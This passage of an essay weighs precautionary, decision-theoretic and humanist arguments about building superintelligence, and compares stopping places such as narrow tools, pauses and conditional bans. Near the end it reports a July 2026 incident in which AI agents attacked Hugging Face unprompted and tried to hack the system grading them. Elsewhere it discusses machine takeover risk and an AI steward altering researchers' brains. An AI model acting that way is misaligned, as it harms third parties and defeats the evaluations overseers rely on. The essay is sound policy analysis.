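In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason why a 10% risk of extinction might be too high, whatever the prize. He held that people may gamble with what is theirs, and in practice can't avoid gambling with some of what belongs to others, but may never stake the existence of humanity. He thought humanity has no right to commit suicide, even if an individual perhaps does, because there is an unconditional duty for humanity to go on existing.

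Jonas allowed an exception for groups smaller than humanity. A leader may risk a nation's whole future to save it from destruction, but not to make it greater, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. This rules out de Garis's gods and Shiller's happier successors, which are both attempts to improve on what exists. Bostrom's surgery argument is harder to dismiss, because he wants to save people from dying. Jonas could reply that every earlier generation has died without humanity ending, so a cure for ageing wouldn't save humanity from destruction. But if a plague were about to kill everyone and only superintelligence could stop it, forbidding people to build it would defeat the purpose of his rule. Whether the rule forbids building superintelligence therefore depends partly on how dangerous it is not to build it.

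Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains as giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. He meant a way of making decisions, unlike the instinctive alarm that de Garis attributes to the Terrans. Critics object that anyone who always discounts optimistic forecasts will end up with false beliefs. Defenders answer that a scientist looking for the truth and a regulator trying to prevent harm can properly use different standards of evidence. That seems right, provided the regulator doesn't conclude that something is probably dangerous just because we should act as if it is.

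### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more limited rule in 2006. It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *We simply do not know*, quotes Gardiner's illustration. One option brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, you should take the second option.

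As a general rule, maximin is absurd. It would keep everyone indoors, since the worst result of crossing a road is death. Gardiner therefore borrowed three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last of these four:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
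- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Superintelligence seems to meet the condition about probabilities, since estimates vary enormously and nobody can check them. But missing probabilities don't always matter. Sunstein describes cases of "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can adopt it without knowing more. Likewise, if the risk from launching now is between 2% and 50%, only people whose maximum acceptable risk falls within that range, such as 20%, need a rule for dealing with ignorance.

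Arguments for caution don't require the probabilities to be unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Bostrom's simplest result, which accepts a risk of up to 97%, doesn't change much unless that extra weight is very large. If a cautious person squares the probability of success, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%, the highest acceptable risk falls only to 83%. To refuse to build at every level of risk, that person would have to consider only the worst case.

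The most problematic condition is that people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country might say that ordinary life is good enough and that a thousand extra years aren't worth a gamble. But the cautious option guarantees a woman with terminal cancer only a few more months, and it would be false and rather insulting to say that she cares little about anything better.

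According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gains can outweigh them. Someone who thinks this about extinction can admit that the cancer patient would gain enormously and still refuse the gamble. But this gives the patient no reason to agree, because the dispute is about whether anything can outweigh a risk of extinction. The condition fits better if future people count and humanity is choosing between building now and building later. A century's delay would take almost nothing away from a very long future, though the patient would still die.

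Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but maximin favours refusing to build superintelligence only if refusal has a better worst case. If humanity refuses, a nuclear war or an engineered disease could still kill everyone. The worst outcome is then the same for both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A Terran can break the tie by arguing that extinction is much less likely after a refusal. This is quite possibly true, but it relies on the kind of probability judgement that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

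Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, finds that scholars on all sides agree that a threat must be realistic to justify precautions. Without this condition, somebody could demand that humanity build superintelligence at once in case hostile aliens are on their way. The threat of machine takeover has some support from analogy, since humans have wiped out many less capable species, and it follows from premises that many researchers accept, but it lacks a detailed mechanism.

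Nielsen thinks critics can reasonably ask for a detailed account of how superintelligence could cause extinction, but gives reasons why they are unlikely to get it. If people can already describe a route to extinction, discovering it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knows of a workable route would be wise not to publish it. These points explain why the missing detail isn't good evidence of safety, but they aren't evidence of danger either, because someone raising a false alarm could use them to excuse the same lack of detail.

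### What people would regret

Another rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to lost benefits. Regret is the difference between what people get and the most they could have got if they had known the facts. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to Bostrom's figures for average remaining years of life.

| | If the machine is safe | If the machine is lethal | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
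|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
| Never launch | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Maximin favours refusal and minimax regret favours launching, although neither rule uses probabilities. People who argue for caution because nobody knows the odds must therefore also decide whether to guard against missing a great benefit.

The result also depends on whether future generations count. If they do, the loss from a lethal launch is everything humanity would otherwise have had. Minimax regret then favours refusal as long as the future without superintelligence is worth more than half as much as the future with it. If people can build a safe machine later, their only regret from refusing now would be the delay.

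Sunstein objects that maximin may be trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should. Real precautions usually cost much more, and he thinks that removing the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. When precautions are expensive, the condition about gains fails. Gardiner's example of insurance suggests a middle case, in which people care about the money they spend on fire insurance but still pay a noticeable premium because losing the house would be so much worse.

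Treating precaution as insurance could also justify more than trivial measures without requiring us to refuse a technology whatever its benefits. Sunstein considers a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", under which officials take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks whose probabilities they can't estimate. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs this approach, and argues that regulators shouldn't wait until they can measure the costs and benefits. The steps could include licences, inspections or a pause. But calling something a possible catastrophe doesn't show that a permanent ban is justified. Sunstein points out that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly out of date.

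*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures people's intuitions about caution, and suggests that various navigation practices capture them better. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps well away from the rocks, but few sailors would call it good seamanship to stay in port forever, even though that would be safer.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

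Sunstein's best-known objection, from 2005, is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If officials must regulate any activity that might endanger health or safety, however speculative the evidence, they must also restrict regulation, because regulation can endanger people too. A ban on superintelligence might prevent the discovery of cures or leave humanity without a defence against some other threat, so a zero-risk rule would forbid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it.

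Defenders of the precautionary principle usually reply that only severe harms should trigger it, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This reply works well for a pesticide but less well for superintelligence, because both building it and refusing to build it could end in extinction. Bostrom stresses that refusal has its own risks and expects them to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

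A Terran does better to aim for the lowest total risk of extinction than for zero risk. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a launch with a 10% risk would be as dangerous as refusing for about 105 years. Waiting would then clearly be more cautious if researchers could make the machine much safer in a few decades. Survival is a reason to launch only if a successful launch would reduce the background risk.

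Nielsen gives a strong reason to doubt that superintelligence would lower the background risk. He argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be very dangerous in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult, because the basic problem is how much power it gives whoever controls it. If superintelligence also makes new weapons easier to invent, building it could raise the background risk.

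The loss of possible cures is a harder objection for the Terran to answer. Under Max More's proactionary principle, regulators should count such losses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them, so causing deaths is worse than failing to provide a cure. This might excuse a government that declined to pay for superintelligence. But a government that bans it stops others from attempting a rescue, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than failing to dive in. The better reply is that building superintelligence might kill everyone.

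People who impose a ban on superintelligence owe something to those who will die waiting for its benefits. The precautionary literature's idea of a "dual purpose" policy, which does some good even if the feared disaster was never going to happen, could help here. A country that refused superintelligence could spend heavily on vaccines and research into ageing. This would save lives, reduce the background risk and make a long wait easier to justify, though it wouldn't help everyone in time.

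### Proof, and one small step at a time

Two recent papers use precaution to change what people must prove. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on international law, where the precautionary principle can apply to threats that scientists still disagree about. It notes that opponents of regulation treat this same disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Under the best-known version of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. That would support regulating AI long before anyone proves it dangerous, but a ban would still have to be cost-effective.

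*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) asks whether general intelligence is good for a species in the long run. It concludes that people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have to show that the risks are manageable, and that opponents shouldn't have to show that they aren't. The paper says this doesn't imply a ban. Bostrom could answer that refusing to build AGI would also lead to deaths, so those who favor refusal should have to prove their case as well. But a wrong refusal is easier to reverse than a wrong decision to build, although reversing it wouldn't help people who had died in the meantime.

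A precautionary rule may never require the officials who accept it to halt AI development. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that what the rule forbids depends on whether officials judge each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose a hundred successive AI systems each add a 0.1% chance of extinction, and officials forbid anything with a risk above 1%. If they judge each system separately, they will approve them all, and the total risk will reach about 9.5%. De Garis imagined a similar progression, in which people replace their household robots every few years until the robots are nearly as clever as their owners.

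Judging the whole series would trigger the rule, but Vredenburgh finds no basis in the precautionary principle for deciding whether to judge it as a whole. She doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change. An accident might frighten them into a ban, but she thinks a regulator would be wrong to permit lax safety in the hope of an accident, because this would use the victims as a means of persuading everyone else.

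There is a fairly good reason to judge the series as a whole. Permitting each small step amounts to permitting all of them, just as someone who always has one more cigarette is a smoker. A rule for the whole series still needs a last permitted step, even though that step looks no more dangerous than the one before. This is why the draft treaty forbids work that materially advances towards superintelligence, not just the final step of building it.

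## Humanist arguments for keeping humans in charge

A precautionary objection to superintelligence ends once somebody proves that the machine is safe, but a humanist objection may not. Suppose a machine never hurt anyone and governed the world wisely, while people had fewer and fewer children until the last person died comfortably of old age. Someone who cares only about safety would have no objection. A humanist, in the sense used here, thinks that human life, judgement and self-government keep their worth even when something else is more intelligent. This view doesn't require atheism, although atheist societies also call themselves humanist, and the Catholic Church holds a version of it.

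Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts opinions about extinction into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a peaceful and voluntary one might not be bad at all. "Further-loss" views add that humanity's absence is bad, while pro-extinctionists would welcome that absence. Humanists hold a further-loss view. Bostrom did too in 2003, but the loss that concerned him was the good lives that nobody would live. Happy machines could make up for that loss, but not so easily for the loss of humanity if humanity matters for its own sake.

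### The universe has no opinion of us

De Garis's favourite argument for artilects is that humanity is too small to matter on a cosmic scale. The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered this kind of argument in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from the end of his life, published in 2006. He says Renaissance writers disagreed about whether human beings were splendid or wretched, but nearly all of them assumed that humans mattered to the cosmos. Luther thought man was hideously fallen and that this was a central concern to God.

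Williams thinks that people who call humanity an insignificant speck still assume there is a cosmic point of view from which importance can be measured, even though they believe they have given up that assumption. If there is no such point of view, humanity can't be insignificant from it. The only points of view are those of particular creatures, and from ours, human lives matter a great deal. He mentions the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

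Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" appears in the work of the nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it to argue that one person's good counts for no more than another's. *Science and Speciesism* quotes him adding an apologetic "if I may say so".

Williams's argument doesn't show that humanity is important in some absolute sense, and he would think it a mistake to try. De Garis could therefore stop appealing to cosmic importance and say that he, as a human being, finds artilects magnificent. That would be more honest, but his preference would then have no more authority than his neighbour's wish for grandchildren.

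It would be odd to build a superintelligence because of what it would think of us, when nobody holds that opinion yet. Once built, it would have a point of view, and if it found humans trivial, that would be a real opinion. Williams allows that we might one day meet other creatures whose opinion of us we could respect.

### Is loyalty to humans a prejudice?

In 1975 the philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Singer was writing about animals, but Shiller makes the same complaint on behalf of artificial minds. On this view, treating someone better because she is human is no more justified than treating someone better because he is white.

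Williams replies that racists have seldom relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false and self-serving claims about the intelligence or character of the people they were excluding. "It's a human being" is a reason that doesn't depend on such claims, and a fire brigade acts on it when it rescues people from a burning building without first asking how clever they are.

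This difference is real, but Williams admits that it doesn't settle whether the preference is a prejudice. A racist could give up all his false theories and say only that he likes his own kind better. He would be more candid than other racists, but he would treat people just as unfairly. Williams therefore needs some further reason to think that loyalty to a species is more respectable than loyalty to a race.

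In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau defends Williams and lists the complaints of the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that species membership is arbitrary because nobody earns it. But nobody earns their parents either, and most people think it is fine to care more about their own mother than about a stranger's. They don't accept harming the stranger's mother for a small benefit to their own. With the same limit, loyalty to humans would allow us to keep our world even if better beings could make more of it, but it wouldn't allow us to torture a conscious machine for fun. Williams accepts something like this limit. He says that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals, and that group loyalties tend to come with lies and violence.

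Singer instead looks at the individual. He thinks killing a person is especially serious because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality, so a being's species doesn't matter in itself. This could apply to machines in two ways. If more of these powers always give a being a stronger claim, an artilect outranks everybody, and infants and people with dementia rank last. If a being only needs to reach a certain level, a machine and a human who both reach it have equal claims, even if the machine is far more intelligent. This threshold version would forbid machines to kill most people and doesn't rely on species, but it leaves out infants and people with dementia. It also gives no reason to object to a peaceful replacement of humans that violates nobody's rights, so humanists need Williams's argument for that case.

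Williams also attacks the impartial standard that his critics use to detect bias. Many utilitarians imagine an Ideal Observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He thinks that experiencing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. But he pictures an observer who notices only suffering, and one who also felt everybody's happiness might decide to spare us. Still, a superintelligence built to be perfectly impartial would be closer to the Ideal Observer than anything that has ever existed, and unlike the observer in the theory, it could act on its conclusions. This gives us some reason to fear a machine that cares about everyone equally, as well as one that cares about nobody.

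### The kindly managers

Williams ends with a science-fiction story about aliens who resemble a safe superintelligence. They are reasonable, benevolent and tolerably good-looking. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble. They propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate on principle, while others organise a resistance under the banner "Defend humanity".

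Goertzel's AI steward, which might even alter the brains of rebellious researchers, has much in common with these managers. A precautionary thinker could welcome it if it worked. The resisters object that people would no longer run their own affairs.

The humanist case is strongest against arrangements that people could never end, even if they came to hate them. People already let others run things for them. Airline passengers, for example, don't vote on how to land the plane, but they can choose another airline, and the pilot can't alter their brains to make them satisfied with the service.

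Self-government could also lead to a vast number of preventable deaths. Suppose a machine government would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Refusing it would then mean 30 million more deaths a year, and no war in history has killed people at that rate. Many people have thought their country's independence worth dying for, but they didn't have to weigh it against so many deaths. A humanist can consistently value self-government highly and value 30 million lives a year more. But a humanist can't accept the machine's greater intelligence as the reason it should rule.

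In the last part of the story, Williams supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. He says that humans who judge everything by universal principles might have to agree with the aliens, though he doesn't say that the aliens would be right. If these humans hesitated, he says, they couldn't be sure that this wasn't one more prejudice. At that point, he thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

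The question is a good one for someone who has been carried away by a theory, but some people have an answer that Williams wouldn't like. Savulescu also complains that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that view, a Cosmist who has thought hard and sides with the artilects may not be mistaken, and Williams can't prove him wrong, though he can still oppose him.

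The question is even less useful when the other party is a machine. If it is respectable for humans to be loyal to their own kind, it is presumably respectable for superintelligences too, and they would be stronger. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and so was he when he struck it down. That view offers little comfort to people who expect superintelligences to win such a conflict.

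Williams says the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. He thinks it would be a serious ethical and practical mistake to take the same attitude to intelligent visitors, who could argue with us. Humans and machines would need terms that both could accept. Williams suggests that for creatures too different to live together, the best option might be a non-aggression pact and some distance.

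### Why strangers in the future matter

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a reason for wanting humanity to continue that doesn't depend on comparing humans with other beings. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Almost everyone would think this mattered, even though they wouldn't be there, and few would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the misery to decide whether it was bad.

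Scheffler thinks the knowledge would also take away the point of much of what people do now. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer probably doesn't expect to live to see one, but works on it anyway. If there were no future patients, the work would seem hardly worth doing.

Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill people you love. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born anywhere for over twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but no generation will follow them. James imagines them sinking into apathy and despair, and losing interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and see less reason to pursue them.

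This counts against Shiller's peaceful replacement, which assumes that humanity could die out in relative comfort with little harm to those still alive. James's world is miserable to live in, even though parts of it are comfortable enough.

Scheffler also gives humanists an answer to Bostrom's line that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Scheffler observes that world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about the fact that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, but they would if births stopped. He concludes that in some ways, the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. If so, building superintelligence risks the loss of future generations, which people depend on more than the long life it offers them.

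One objection is that people are calm about their own deaths because they can't prevent them. Scheffler answers that the characters in the novel can't prevent extinction either, and they are not calm. Another objection is that the characters despair because they had expected humanity to go on, whereas everyone grows up knowing they will die. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more cheerful.

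He may well be right, but his evidence is a novel and his own sense of how people would react, and he says neither has special authority. Resignation to death could also end quickly if a treatment appeared. People lived with smallpox for centuries, but stopped regarding deaths from it as a fact of life once there was a vaccine. Someone with 1,400 years ahead of her could finish the cancer research herself, so she might need future generations less, at least for the first few centuries.

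A sudden extinction would also leave nobody to feel the despair that James describes. Scheffler's argument against a risky launch therefore has to rest on what people value now. Anyone who works on something they won't live to finish already relies on others to continue it.

### Would machines do instead?

Scheffler writes of our successors as people who will share our values. Danaher, who favours creating artificial offspring, thinks our successors needn't be human. In a post for the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, he defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings" in conditions roughly like ours. He says it would be enough for them to be persons in the way we are and have similar goals.

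That is plausible for some projects. A composer might be delighted with an audience of machines that really enjoyed music. The cancer researcher would be less pleased, because machines would have no use for a cure, and a couple who want grandchildren are unlikely to accept machines instead. Someone trying to keep a religion or a language alive could accept machine heirs if they actually prayed or spoke the language among themselves, but not a perfect recording in an archive.

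The machines best able to continue our unfinished work are therefore the ones most like us. De Garis's artilects would be poor candidates, because he values them for thoughts as far beyond us as general relativity is beyond a mouse. They would probably have little use for our work, so a Cosmist who wants unimaginably superior successors can't also promise that they will continue it.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), offers a different reason to keep humanity going, which doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He favors the view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. The alternative he considers is that humanity should survive because that allows more happy people to live. People often value a language for its own sake. They want it to survive, but they don't want as many speakers as possible,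 and they wouldn't swap it for a language with a richer vocabulary. If humanity is valuable in the same way, 10³⁸ simulated minds don't automatically outweigh it.

Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that discusses his closing pages, suggests that most people, when pressed, seem to use the word for something like a corporate body that exists independently of its members, rather than for all living humans taken together. Such a body could come to include machines. An orchestra that replaces its players one at a time over a century is still the same orchestra, and it might still be if some of the new players were machines that had learned from the old ones. But if the new players shot the old ones and took their instruments, few people would say that the orchestra had survived, however well it played. The final value of humanity could therefore allow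 a slow and friendly succession, but it gives no support to risking a massacre.

The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually come to favour ending the species sooner, leaving our descendants with a possibly tragic conflict between the two. Humanists who follow Williams can accept this, since they never claimed to be impartial. It is a bigger problem for Frick's supporters, who need humanity to be worth preserving even to someone with no stake in it.

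### Who says humans must stay in control

Several powerful people and institutions now use humanist language about AI, but most accept very advanced machines under certain conditions. The clearest example is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who set up a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) describes this as advanced AI designed to stay controllable, aligned and in humanity's service.

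Suleyman (2025) made firmer commitments in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for the opinion site Project Syndicate. He rejects a system that can endlessly improve itself for whatever purpose it might arrive at. He wants "domain-specific superintelligence" that brings practical benefits, and says it must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports for Semafor that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", but also said he wanted to accelerate the technology.

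A domain-specific machine may not be superintelligence at all. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a longer statement of the plan, Suleyman (2025) uses the word for AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, not just those in one field. Chess programs have played far better than people for decades without threatening anyone's self-government. A Terran might have no quarrel with Microsoft if it builds only narrow systems. But if it builds a general one, Suleyman would need evidence for the promise that the machine will stay subordinate forever, which de Garis says nobody can make.

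The Catholic Church has a different idea of what makes humans special. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments that Pope Francis approved, treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created humans in his own image. A passage quoted in Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025) encourages science as a way for people to collaborate with God in perfecting creation, provided they use it responsibly. Another passage, in the USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, calls AI an extension of human power, like any tool, and says that its future capabilities are unpredictable but that humanity's past atrocities are a clear warning.

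The note condemns as idolatry any attempt to put a human artefact in God's place, which is nearly a description of de Garis's religious argument for artilects, but it doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, didn't call for one either when he told the cardinals, two days after his election in May 2025, that AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. The religious case has an advantage over Williams's because a believer doesn't have to give up the idea that humans matter absolutely, but it persuades mainly believers.

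The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most recent of these statements on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
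- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these forbids superintelligence, but the principle may demand more than Burnham has asked for. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If humans must always keep control, and nobody has reliable evidence that they could control such systems, it seems to follow that companies shouldn't build them yet.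 Burnham hasn't drawn that conclusion in public. The institute also said that it remains highly uncertain whether AI will outrun human control.

The principle also leaves open which humans should be in control. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham with Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Control by such a president would be human control, and so would control by a dictator. Burnham says elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which is much closer to what humanists mean by self-government.

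### Does refusing betray humanism?

Transhumanists can claim the humanist tradition for themselves. Many Renaissance writers admired human beings for what they could make of themselves. In Pico della Mirandola's 1486 oration on human dignity, God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and may shape himself as he likes. Williams mentions an older idea, which Plato attributes to Protagoras, that humans have fewer natural defences than other animals but more than make up for it with reason. People have since used reason to invent spectacles, anaesthetics and vaccines. A transhumanist can argue that if superintelligence could end cancer and ageing, it would be strange to refuse to build it out of respect for humanity.

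This is a strong argument against a permanent ban. Humanists say that each human life has great worth, so they can't dismiss 170,000 deaths a day. They also can't appeal to people's judgement about their own lives and then ignore patients who would accept considerable danger for a cure.

It is weaker as a defence of replacement. When Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, he described it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A woman cured of Alzheimer's disease gets her own life back, but she gains nothing if a machine takes her place. Pico's Adam was also supposed to do the shaping himself. If a superintelligence made every discovery and every important decision, people might be in perfect health but stop growing, like students whose tutor does all their homework.

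If narrow systems like the ones Suleyman describes can find the cures, people can have the medicine without giving up control, and humanists and most transhumanists have little to argue about. If only a general superintelligence can find them, they have to decide how long the sick should wait while researchers find out whether anyone can control it. A humanist could also support people who want to enlarge their own minds gradually, as long as their neighbours keep a say in how the world is run. De Garis's example of the mother and the grain of sugar shows how hard it might be to protect that say, because a child whose thinking is a trillion times greater than everyone else's could make their votes meaningless without breaking a law.

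## Whether anything workable lies between building and refusing

A reader once asked de Garis why people couldn't stop just short of the artilect and build only machines that aren't sentient. As a test, the reader suggested putting the machine in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognised itself.

De Garis prints the letter in his 2001 draft. He answers that the reader ignores "silicon rights", because many Cosmists would regard destroying that machine as murder. He then lists the attractions of building artilects, such as creating the planet's next dominant species and finally getting to work on the "big things", and warns the reader not to underestimate how many people they will sway. He may be right, but this only explains why some people won't want to stop. It doesn't mean they will succeed, since most of the many governments that would like nuclear weapons don't have them.

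The mirror test is a poor one, since magpies pass it and a machine could kill everyone without being aware of anything. But stopping short is closer to de Garis's own idea of refusal than he admits. In his glossary, the Terrans want to ban only artilects above a "safe-for-humans" level of intelligence, so they could keep their cleaning robots and teaching machines. Whether the choice is yes-or-no therefore depends on whether people can maintain such a limit.

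De Garis doubts that there is a workable middle course between building superintelligence and refusing to build it. He predicts a "creeping Cosmism", in which nearly every institution wants its computers to be "just a little smarter" to solve some problem. These small improvements could eventually produce an artilect, his term for a superintelligent machine, even if nobody ever decided to build one.

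### Possible stopping places

The main proposals differ in what people could still build and in who would have to comply.

| Option | What people may build | What they may not build | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop just short | Anything up to a set level of ability | Anything above it | Every developer able to reach the level |
| Narrow tools | Systems limited in scope or kept under close direction | Systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once | Developers, chip makers and owners of large data centres |
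| Protective technologies first | Anything, but defences get money and talent first | Nothing, unless another rule makes dangerous work wait | Funders, and developers if the order is to hold |
| Pause until machines pass tests | Existing machines, and safety research on them | More capable machines that haven't passed | All leading developers |
| Conditional prohibition | Tools short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, until the stated conditions hold | Everyone, everywhere |

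Merging with machines and Goertzel's AI nanny also fall between de Garis's two answers. But both would create something more intelligent than people, so they are ways of building rather than ways to stop short of it.

Stopping just short of superintelligence requires a level to stop at, but machines don't improve at every task together. Pocket calculators, for example, have been far better than people at arithmetic for fifty years. A workable rule would instead have to name dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, help someone make a biological weapon, or do AI research without human supervision. Developers could test for each of these, though they might not think of every ability that matters.

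In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable at one task, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would encourage tools like these and forbid systems that have all three properties to a high degree. He would enforce this partly by capping computing power at about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties.

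Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had described a world of such tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagined a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a text or checking a design, and then stops. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could, including the research needed to improve the services, without any single machine needing long-term goals of its own.

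The weakness of both schemes is that people can connect tools. Someone could make a collection of services behave like a single agent by writing a program that chooses which service to use next and continues until it reaches a goal. Customers would often pay for this, because they would rather buy a finished job than buy and supervise twenty tools. A rule about narrow tools must therefore also cover how people combine them.

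Developing protective technologies first is the easiest option to start, since any government or rich donor can do it without anybody else's agreement. Bostrom has long recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls "differential technological development". Protective technologies might include faster vaccine design, more secure software and ways of inspecting a machine's aims. But if the dangerous work continues in the meantime, funding defences may not be enough to keep up with it. Some technologies are also both protective and dangerous. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help either defenders or attackers, depending on who uses it first.

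These technologies may be most useful for making the other options workable. If a chip could reliably report what it was being used for without revealing trade secrets, governments would find it much easier to agree on limits.

### Pausing and banning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. None of the leading companies paused. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause then would have gained them little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

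Amodei calls his proposal "pacing". Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. He sets out three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies can't always coordinate legally.
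- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Most of the slowing down would happen in the last two steps, which no company can take alone.

A pause that ends when machines pass a test also needs a test they can't cheat. One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other targets without being asked to. They also tried to hack into the system grading them. Developers noticed this attempt, but a more capable machine might succeed undetected.

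A conditional prohibition goes further than a pause. The signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition that governments should not lift until two conditions hold:

- There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
- There must also be "strong public buy-in".

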